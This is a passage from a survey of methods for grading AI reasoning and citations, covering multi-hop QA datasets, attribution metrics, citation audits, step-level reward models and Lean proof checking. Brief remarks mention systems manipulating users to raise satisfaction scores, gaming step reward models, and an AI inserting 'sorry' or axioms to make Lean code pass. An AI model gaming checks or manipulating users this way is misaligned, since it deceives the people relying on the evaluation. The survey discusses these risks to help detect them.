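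The team therefore assembled its questions from single-step ones. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" contains that name, so the two can be joined to ask who succeeded Namibia's first president. Before joining a pair, the team checked it with trained models, represented here by M:

M(second question with the linking name hidden, paragraphs) ≠ its answer, and M(first question, no paragraphs) ≠ its answer.

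The first condition removes questions whose last step gives the answer away. One HotpotQA question that would have failed it asks for the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so the question can be answered without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. The second condition removes first steps that a model can answer from memory. Only 26.5% of the candidate second questions passed.

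People then rewrote the surviving combinations as natural questions of two to four steps. The dataset has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractors come from the same pool as the gold paragraphs, so a model cannot recognize the evidence by its style.

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning, by the 2020 probe | 68.8 | 37.8 |

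Shortcuts became much less effective but did not disappear. The 37.8 scored through disconnected reasoning is still large compared with the 49.8 scored by the best model tested on MuSiQue. The filter could also remove only the shortcuts that its own models found. When the team reran the filter on the finished questions, using models trained on the new dataset, about a fifth of the second questions failed.

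A second version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps. As in the 2020 test, a model scores nothing for a pair if it misjudges whether either set of paragraphs is enough to answer the question. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 under this rule, down from 35.7.

### EntailmentBank: grading the whole tree

MuSiQue made it harder to answer without connecting facts, but it still scored only the answer and the paragraphs. EntailmentBank, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, scores the connection itself. It has 1,840 school science questions with their correct answers. For each one, trained annotators built a tree that starts from simple facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions, and ends with a statement that combines the question and answer. A typical step joins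 "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" to the fact that reflective objects reflect light, and concludes that a mirror reflects light. The annotators used the everyday standard of entailment. A tree took about 20 minutes to build.

The system receives the correct answer and has to produce the tree. A program matches its nodes to those of the gold tree and checks three things:

- Leaves: did the system use the right starting facts?
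- Steps: does each step combine exactly the same inputs as in the gold tree?
- Intermediate conclusions: is each new sentence close enough in meaning to the gold one, according to an automatic similarity measure?

Each part gets an F1 score. The strictest rule, "AllCorrect", gives the tree a 1 if every leaf, step and intermediate conclusion is right, and a 0 otherwise. Dalvi and colleagues tested a model in three conditions.

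| What the system received | Leaves, F1 | Steps, F1 | Intermediate conclusions, F1 | Entire tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the facts in the gold tree | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| Those facts mixed with distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| A full collection of facts to search | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

The middle row separates finding facts from combining them. The system chose exactly the right facts for 48.8% of the questions, but only about half of the trees it built from those facts were correct throughout. One error was on a question about whether a person outside a dark room can see someone inside. The system picked the right facts but joined them in the wrong order, and concluded that the person can when the answer is no. A score based only on marked sentences would not have shown this error.

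The strictest rule also rejects valid trees. If the gold tree combines three facts in one step, and a system combines two first and then adds the third, its leaves score 100% and its steps 0%, although the reasoning is valid. People who judged 50 trees from the easiest condition accepted 58%, compared with about 35% for the program. A gold tree is one of several valid arguments, so requiring every node to match it measures agreement with the annotator as well as correctness.

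### How researchers use these datasets now

These scores come from models dating from 2018 to 2021, and current models are far more capable. Researchers still use the datasets, but often without grading the evidence. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses MuSiQue's single-step questions for training and scores only the final short answer. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) uses HotpotQA and MuSiQue to test search over their gold and distractor paragraphs.

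Gold evidence also helps researchers find out where a system fails. *PRISM* (2025) found that a system had retrieved all the gold evidence for about 37% of its wrong answers on HotpotQA and 53% on MuSiQue. The study counted any answer that did not exactly match the gold answer as wrong, so some of these may have been correct but worded differently.

*Compiled Memory* (2026) still uses HotpotQA's joint score, in a simplified form that multiplies answer F1 by evidence F1. This would give 0.44 instead of 0.46 in the Malfunkshun example. In the study, an agent extracted lessons from its past attempts to improve its performance. When the lessons covered only how to reach the answer, answer F1 rose but evidence F1 fell.

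Memorisation is a bigger problem now than in 2018, because many current models may have seen the Wikipedia articles in training. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses HotpotQA without its paragraphs to test what models have memorised. Makers of new tests try to screen out questions that models can answer from memory. For *RECON* (2026), three models attempted 1,604 questions without the documents, and the team removed the 190 that at least two answered correctly. *REALHOP* (2026) instead rebuilds 790 MuSiQue questions with newly invented names as answers, so that models cannot recall them, and adds competing sentences that look relevant but do not support the answer.

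The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes that language models still frequently bypass multi-step reasoning, and it calls for tests without shortcuts. *Omanic* (2026) offers 967 four-step questions with a recorded answer for every step, so a grader can locate the step at which a model's reasoning breaks. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) grades the reasoning that models write out. People labelled errors in models' responses to questions from datasets such as MuSiQue, taking about four minutes per response for the harder ones. To cover more responses, the researchers gave a language model the same guidelines and used it as a judge.

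## 2021 to 2026: checking the citations in generated prose

Gold evidence works when the makers of a test choose the texts in advance and know what a complete answer needs. Neither condition holds when a language model searches the web and replies in paragraphs. Its reply may contain twenty statements that the annotators did not foresee and cite pages they have not read. Most of those pages would be missing from a list of gold evidence, however good they were. The grader therefore has to judge each statement against the source that the system cites for it.

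### "According to the source"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual standard for this judgment, Attributable to Identified Sources. In its main example, a user asks a system about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old".

Annotators judge the reply in two stages. In the first, they see the reply and the earlier conversation, but not the source, and decide whether they can tell what the reply means. In this example, they can tell it means that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source is hidden because annotators who have read it tend to fill in whatever an unclear reply leaves out.

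In the second stage, annotators see the source and apply a test to the full meaning of the reply:

A statement s, made at time t, is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

The source gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the reply passes. As in the PASCAL contests, the reader may make a short inference. The definition mentions time because some statements become true or false as time passes, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which became true only in late 2016.

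Annotators judge the whole output, and it fails if any detail is unsupported. This standard is strict, but judging the output as a whole can catch sentences that each match the source but are misleading together, for instance because they put events in the wrong order.

The standard does not test whether the source is true, and a statement that fails it may still be true. In one set of conversations, only 15.6% of the understandable human-written replies were attributable to the supplied source. Access to the evidence did raise scores when Rashkin and colleagues tested a small model: 87.9% of its understandable replies passed when it could read the relevant document, compared with 25.2% for a version that answered without it.

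### GopherCite and the verbatim quotation

GopherCite, a system from the AI company DeepMind, quotes the relevant sentence from its source so that the reader doesn't have to search a long web page for it. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They trained the model to write an answer, then a document title, then a quotation. While the model was writing the quotation, software allowed only text that appeared word for word in the document, so the model could not invent a quotation.

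Raters then decided whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation.

A comparison on the factual questions shows that a genuine quotation guarantees little. The team paired correct answers with different parts of the right Wikipedia article.

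| Text attached to the correct answer | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence most similar in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The passage that a human annotator had chosen | 83.5% |

The text in every row passes a check that it exists and comes from the right article. The answers are the same in every row, so the differences come from the choice of text. Even the most similar sentence, a typical piece of near-miss evidence, failed almost half the time.

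GopherCite's format also limited it to one quotation from one document so, like a TREC response, it could not fully support the answer to the Korlund Bridge question, which needs two texts. Supported answers could also be false. On a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters often found the answers plausible and supported, but few of the answers were true. For example, a quotation about a fictional world can support a statement that is false in the real one. The model also wrote its answer before the quotation, so the quotation does not show what the answer relied on.

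### Citation recall and precision

Human raters are slow and expensive. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the judgment in a test called ALCE. Systems answer its 3,000 questions using collections of 100-word passages, with up to three citations per sentence. A trained model, written φ below, returns 1 if a text entails a statement and 0 otherwise.

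Let s be a sentence, C the set of passages cited for it, and c one of those passages.

Recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

c is redundant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

Precision(c) = 1 if Recall(s) = 1 and c is not redundant, and 0 otherwise.

Citation recall is the average score over all sentences, and citation precision is the average score over all citations. A cited passage is redundant only if it can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. Two passages that each support the whole sentence both count, because writers often give several sources for an important claim.

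Suppose a system writes three sentences about the Korlund Bridge, with four citations. Text 1 says the bridge opened in 1931 and that Ilse Tarn designed it. Text 2 says Tarn studied engineering in Bergen.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ilse Tarn, who studied engineering in Bergen, designed the Korlund Bridge." | Text 1, Text 2 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| "The Korlund Bridge opened in 1931." | Text 1, toll page | 1 | 1, 0 |
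| "The Korlund Bridge carries 4,000 cars a day." | None | 0 | None to score |

The first sentence needs both texts, so neither is redundant. For the second, Text 1 is enough, and the toll page has no information about 1931. Recall is 2/3 (0.67) and precision is 3/4 (0.75). If the third sentence also cited the toll page, and the page contained no traffic figures, recall would stay the same and precision would fall to 3/5.

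The rule for redundancy can penalize accurate citations. Suppose the first sentence also cites Text 3, a newspaper article that names Tarn as the designer but doesn't mention Bergen. Texts 2 and 3 now support the sentence without Text 1, and Texts 1 and 2 support it without Text 3. Neither Text 1 nor Text 3 is sufficient alone, so ALCE marks both as redundant, although removing both would leave the sentence unsupported. Adding one accurate source has cut the sentence's precision from 2/2 to 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalizes partial support, but they had no model that could recognize it reliably.

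Citation scores are also easy to raise by copying. On one of ALCE's three sets of questions, a program that returned the top search result and cited it scored 99.4 out of 100 for both recall and precision. A program that returned only the first two sentences of that result scored 98.7, but its replies contained only 18.9% of the required answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's. ALCE therefore scores correctness and fluency separately from citations.

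In the opposite case, a model answered from memory and software then attached the closest passages. On questions that called for an explanation, the model scored 18.6 for correctness, against 12.0 when it read passages first, but its citation recall was only 15.5, against 51.1. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on which score is used.

### What the audits found

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) carried out an early large audit of commercial products in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to four search engines that write cited answers, and 34 trained annotators judged the results. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Every statement about the outside world needed a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

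They scored partial support more generously than ALCE did. A partly supporting citation counts if all the citations together support the sentence and none does so alone. All three citations in the Text 3 example would therefore count.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
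| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Engines with more accurate citations tended to seem less useful, with a correlation of −0.96, but that figure comes from only four products.

Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from sources explains this. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. The citations were accurate, but the answer was not very useful.

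These products have changed greatly since 2023, and later audits cover research agents that write long reports. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, compare two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources a model judge says support it. In their worked example, seven statements share five sources:

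- Citation accuracy: four of the seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, giving 4/7.
- Citation thoroughness: the support grid has ten marks, and the answer cites four of them, giving 4/10.
- Unsupported statements: one of the six relevant statements has no support in any listed source, giving 1/6.

The second grid separates two faults that citation recall combines. A statement may cite the wrong source when another listed source supports it, or it may have no support in any listed source.

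Across the systems tested, citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80%. Among the research agents, 74.6% of YouChat's relevant statements and 97.5% of Perplexity's had no support in any listed source. These two figures may be somewhat too high, because a statement could count as unsupported if its only support was on a page the software could not read. About 15% of the pages were unreadable, often because of a paywall.

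Long reports raise another difficulty, because writers do not repeat a citation in every sentence. A report might say, "Ilse Tarn designed the Korlund Bridge [Text 1]. She studied engineering in Bergen [Text 2]. The bridge's designer therefore studied in Norway." The last sentence gives the answer but has no citation, so ALCE would give it a recall of 0.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, handle this by tracing claims backwards. A model identifies the earlier sentences on which a sentence depends, and the sentence inherits their citations:

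V(s) = C(s), together with C(r) for every earlier sentence r on which s depends.

C(s) is the set of citations in the sentence itself, and V(s) is the set the judge checks that sentence against. The last Korlund sentence would inherit both texts and pass. The method suits multi-step answers, but it depends on the model finding the right earlier sentences. It also leaves some claims unchecked, because the software sorts claims into six types and checks only the three for which it can find a citation somewhere in the report.

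DEER consists of 50 report-writing tasks and scores reports on several ten-point scales. One of them, information integrity, covers whether sources support the claims.

| Model, with reasoning | Integrity without search | Integrity with search | Soundness of analysis without search | Soundness of analysis with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.27 | 7.03 | 5.48 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5 | 2.11 | 5.63 | 6.18 | 6.08 |
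| Qwen3-235B | 1.12 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 4.34 |

Searching greatly improved the evidence, but the analysis became slightly or considerably worse. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can make a report's argument less clear.

### From a working link to a supported fact

The May 2026 audit by Onweller and colleagues covered 14 models and 130 research queries. It tested whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether the page supported the stated facts. A citation failed the third test if the page did not mention a fact or the judge was uncertain.

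| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts | Fall from first test to third, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 52.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 60.4 |

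The other eight models also fell within this range of 22 to 60 points. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links but ranked in the lower half for factual support. A reader who clicks a few links and finds the pages on topic therefore learns little about whether they support the claims.

The team also varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches or page visits, for two of the models. With a limit of two calls, the pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited claims. The figure fell to 45.9% with ten calls and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with two calls to 57.9% with 150. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

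Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, because the models had more sources to keep apart. The rule that uncited sentences inherit the citation at the end of their passage may also have contributed. If more searching led to longer passages between citations, more sentences would have failed. DEER's method of linking sentences by meaning would help separate the two explanations.

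### A bad answer, or a good answer with missing citations

Low citation recall can have two different causes. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) illustrates them with a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004.

Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish response failure from citation failure. Answering "1960" is a response failure, because no combination of the documents can support it. Answering "28 March 2004" but citing only the report of the coup is a citation failure. The answer is right and the evidence was available, but the citations leave out a step. ALCE's recall would be 0 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a model that needs to answer better from one that only needs to cite better.

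To measure citation failure alone, they calculated recall only for questions the model answered correctly. They tested 18 models on several datasets, including MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps.

| Model, on MuSiQue | Questions answered correctly | Gold evidence cited, all questions | Gold evidence cited, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6% | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.8% | 66.2% | 74.2% |
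| Qwen3-32B | 54.4% | 62.5% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.6% | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Excluding wrong answers raised every score, but a substantial gap remained. The difficulty came from having several steps. When a single document contained the answer, all four models cited it at least 98% of the time.

The missing citations were mostly for the early steps. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer, such as the report of the coup, but often omitted the ones that led to it. On MuSiQue, they cited more of the evidence when the material had probably been in their training data. This gives little support to the idea that they omitted citations for the earlier facts because they had already learned them in training.

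Buchmann and Gurevych could separate the two failures only because their datasets came with known answers and gold evidence. An auditor checking a report on an open question has neither. DeepTRACE's grids are a partial substitute, because they show when a source on the system's own list supports a statement that does not cite it.

### CiteEval: looking beyond the cited passage

All these methods mainly check whether sources support statements. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that this is too narrow a standard for a good citation.

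CiteEval argues that the quality of a citation depends on what else the system could have cited. In one example, an answer about Newton's first law cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script supports the statement, so the citation gets full marks for recall, but a physics book would have been a better source. Conversely, a passage that supports only half of a statement gets no credit, even if it was the best one available and would have helped the reader. CiteEval therefore shows the judge all the passages the system retrieved, along with the question and the full response.

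The other reason is that some statements do not come from retrieved passages. Annotators traced each statement in 1,200 responses to its origin. They attributed 87.0% to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the response, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. Those based on earlier parts of the response include conclusions such as "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories". CiteEval leaves the last three groups unscored because no retrieved passage would be the right thing to cite.

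For the remaining statements, annotators rated the citations from 1 to 5. CiteEval's automatic score correlated with these ratings at 0.731, compared with 0.409 for a recall measure like ALCE's. Much of that improvement may come from a stronger judge model. CiteEval uses GPT-4o, while the older measure used a much weaker model. A recall measure that also used GPT-4o reached 0.607. The annotators had also followed CiteEval's guidelines, which favours a score built on the same principles.

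The case for considering better sources is strong, but the exemptions are harder to defend. If a model adds phenol's chemical formula from memory, the reader still cannot check it, which is why Liu and colleagues required a source for every statement about the outside world. The exemption for conclusions matters most for multi-step questions. "The bridge's designer therefore studied in Norway" is the answer to the question and the only sentence that combines the two texts. Xu and colleagues would leave it unscored because it follows from earlier sentences, whereas DEER would check it against both texts.

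## 2022 to 2026: grading the steps of mathematical arguments, up to computer-checked proofs

Almost every sentence in a mathematical solution is a conclusion drawn from earlier ones, the kind of sentence that CiteEval does not score. These conclusions usually have no source to cite, so a grader has to decide whether each step follows from those before it. Many mathematical problems also have a final answer that a program can check, so researchers can grade the same solution on both its steps and its answer.

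### Similar accuracy, different reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared models trained on answers with models trained on steps. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. One model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The other wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and learned from those that ended in the right number, whether or not their steps made sense.

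The team reported two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of test problems that the model got wrong. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems for which human raters found at least one wrong step, so it measures how often a correct answer was unsupported. Each model again wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and the team chose one using either the most common answer or a reward model, a model trained to score solutions.

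| Trained on | How the solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Steps | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The models in the first two rows differ by only 1.2 points in accuracy, but the one trained on answers reached its correct answers by faulty steps almost twice as often. Combining the two rates shows that it solved about 61% of the problems with sound reasoning, compared with 69% for the model trained on steps.

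One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on answers correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get 12. The answer is right, but a student could not learn anything from the second step.

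Raters often disagreed about which solutions contained mistakes. For the model in the first row, at least one of the two raters found a mistake in 31.7% of the solutions, but both did in only 7.9%. The table gives the midpoint, 19.8%. For the model in the second row, which was trained on steps, the figures were 18.0% and 4.8%. It did better under either standard, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how strict the standard is.

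### Using step scores to choose a solution

To train the reward model on steps, Uesato and colleagues asked raters to find the first major mistake in each solution, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake was labeled "correct", and the mistake and everything after it were labeled "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. The reward model trained on answers needed no raters, because every step got the same label as the solution's final answer.

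The team then used the scores as weighted votes. If r(y) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that solution y is correct, the total for an answer f is:

Total(f) = the sum of r(y) over all solutions y that end in f.

The answer with the highest total score wins, and the user sees the highest-scoring solution that reaches it. Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and one ends in 14, with a score of 0.9. The answer 12 would win a simple vote, but 14 wins the weighted vote by 0.9 to 0.5.

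The reward model trained on answers had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the final answer, which would explain why this model reduced the trace error almost as much as the one trained on steps. They caution that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the outcome score, for example when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

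Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more step labels, on harder problems. People read model-written solutions to competition problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels. The reward model trained on them estimated the probability p that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product:

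Score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

A ten-step solution scores 0.82 if every step gets 0.98, but only 0.25 if one of those steps gets 0.3 instead. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem gave the right answer to 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. Step labels therefore improved accuracy as well as reasoning, whereas they had barely improved accuracy on the school problems. But the two reward models had different training sets, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

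Labels like these are expensive because the people who write them must understand the mathematics. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a program has a model complete the solution many times after a given step and scores the step by the share of completions that reach the right answer. But this measures whether the model can still succeed after the step, not whether the step is correct. The sentence about "2 days in a day" could get a high score, because a model that has written it may well go on to multiply six by two.

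*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a reward model trained to score reasoning steps can be gamed and is hard to inspect, two weaknesses that checking answers by program had removed. It notes that some researchers now train these models with formal verification tools instead of human labels.

### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can name the earliest wrong step in a solution or confirm that every step is correct. It has 3,400 model-written solutions in which people marked that step, if there was one. Half of the solutions end in the right answer, and the marks show how many of those still contain an error.

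| Source of the problems | Correct answers examined | Containing a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH, competition problems | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad problems | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share of correct answers with a faulty step rose with difficulty for every model that had written solutions. This weakens the assumption that wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. The assumption holds for school problems, but on the hardest set more than half of the correct answers came with a faulty step. Checking only the answer therefore tells us less about the reasoning as the problems get harder.

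Step-level reward models did poorly at this test. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), most of them failed to generalize beyond the easier sets, GSM8K and MATH. General language models told to criticize each step often did better, as did a reward model trained on the labels Lightman and colleagues collected. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about as good as GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini, which OpenAI had built for reasoning. These models are now old, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a reward model that picks good solutions can also locate mistakes.

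### What counts as an error

Suppose a problem asks how many pens Mira has left after she buys three packs of four and gives two away. A system writes three steps: "3 + 4 = 7 pens. No, that should be 3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10." The answer is right, and the system has corrected its own mistake.

Graders using the rule of Uesato and colleagues would label all three steps incorrect, because no step after the first major mistake can count as correct. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a reward model for several subjects, allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake, so only the first step would be labeled bad. In ProcessBench, the correct response is to identify that first step, regardless of what follows.

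These rules suit different purposes. Someone studying where a model tends to go wrong needs to know where the first mistake is, even if the model later fixed it. A student or engineer who will rely on the finished argument needs to know whether it still depends on the mistake, and here it doesn't. Current models often try an approach and abandon it partway, so a rule that fails every solution with an early error would reject many sound arguments.

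Valid solutions that differ from the reference raise a similar problem. Uesato and colleagues showed raters a reference solution but asked them to look for mistakes, not differences. When the team instead used a program to compare the intermediate numbers with those in the reference, the final-answer error was slightly higher, at 15.9%. A person who adds 4 + 4 + 4 instead of multiplying may reach 8 before 12, and a program that expects only 12 could count the 8 against the solution.

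*VersaPRM* accepts a step that leads in the wrong direction if it was a logical thing to try, and does not require steps to match a reference. But its rules also mark a step as bad if verifying it would take long calculations or obscure references. This keeps the grader's work manageable but fails some correct steps of a kind common in research mathematics.

### From final answers to full proofs

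An inequality problem can be graded on its answer, its argument or both. For example, a problem might ask for the largest number C for which a/b + b/a ≥ C whenever a and b are positive. Setting a and b both to 1 gives 2, the right answer, but one example cannot show that no other pair gives a smaller value. A proof can start from (a − b)² ≥ 0, which means that a² + b² ≥ 2ab, and divide by ab to get a/b + b/a ≥ 2.

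The IneqMath test, introduced in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), uses olympiad-level problems of this sort. The task is either to find the best bound, as in the example above, or to determine which relation holds between two expressions. One model judge checks the final answer, and four others each check the steps for a different kind of fault. Accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points when the steps were graded as well as the answer. Even OpenAI's o1, among the strongest models at the time, satisfied all five judges on fewer than 10% of the problems.

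Using four step judges makes the test strict, partly because of the judges' own mistakes. If each wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, together they would reject about 19%. That error would be substantial, but far too small to explain a drop of 65 points.

Other problems have no short answer to grade. The USA Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems that require full proofs, each worth seven points. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had human experts grade 11 leading models' attempts at the 2025 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Models of the same generation had done very well in contests that grade only a final number.

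Proof scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* reports that an OpenAI model earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. The contest and markers were different, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for the marking to explain.

The same post discusses OpenAI's attempts at First Proof, a later challenge. For some problems, people at the company picked the best of a few attempts. A proof selected this way can be entirely correct, but users cannot infer from it how often the model's first attempt would be correct.

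By autumn 2026, AI systems were writing proofs of research-level theorems faster than experts could read them. Many came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

### How Lean checks a proof

The mathematician Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a person could in theory do this by hand, but the number of steps makes a computer necessary. With Lean, the work has three parts:

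1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from a library or adding new ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, which may cite any theorem already in the library.
3. A small program called the kernel checks every inference. If one is invalid, Lean rejects the proof.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A, then assumes B. It repeats A, which is allowed because A is already an assumption. It then concludes that B implies A, and finally that if A is true, B implies A. Each line uses one of the checker's rules. If the proof had instead concluded that B implies some other statement C, no rule would have allowed it.

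Lean doesn't compare a proof with a reference solution, so a valid proof passes even if its approach is unusual. If the kernel works and the proof has no gaps, small doubts also don't add up over a long proof the way they do under the everyday standard of entailment.

Both conditions need checking. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. An AI system trying to make its code pass could use either, so a checker has to look for them. The kernel can also have faults, and in 2026 Lean's developers found one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false theorem. To reduce this risk, mathematicians can export a proof and check it with independent software, as Lean's creator explains (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*).

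The biggest change is that formalizing a proof now takes less human work. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now translate proofs into Lean themselves.

| Theorem | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, mostly human work | About 20 work-years | About 500,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic's AI, 2026 | 11 days | 13 million |
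| Classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's AI, 2026 | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Lean's main mathematical library has 2.5 million lines, built by more than 700 people over about nine years. Nobody is going to read 43 million lines. Lean makes it unnecessary to read the proof, but someone still has to read the statement being proved.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. It cannot check whether that statement is the one the author described in English. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates the danger with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

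For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so anyone who tried would soon notice the mistake.

An error that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a deliberate example from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The trick depends on subtraction. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Compare two ways of saying that primes p and q add up to an even number n of at least 6:

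Correct: p + q = n

Misstated: (p + q) − n = 0

In ordinary arithmetic, these mean the same thing. In Lean, the second is also true whenever p + q is smaller than n, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts as 0. Six separate kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated theorem is true, but that theorem has almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, 3 + 3 gave the correct total only for 6.

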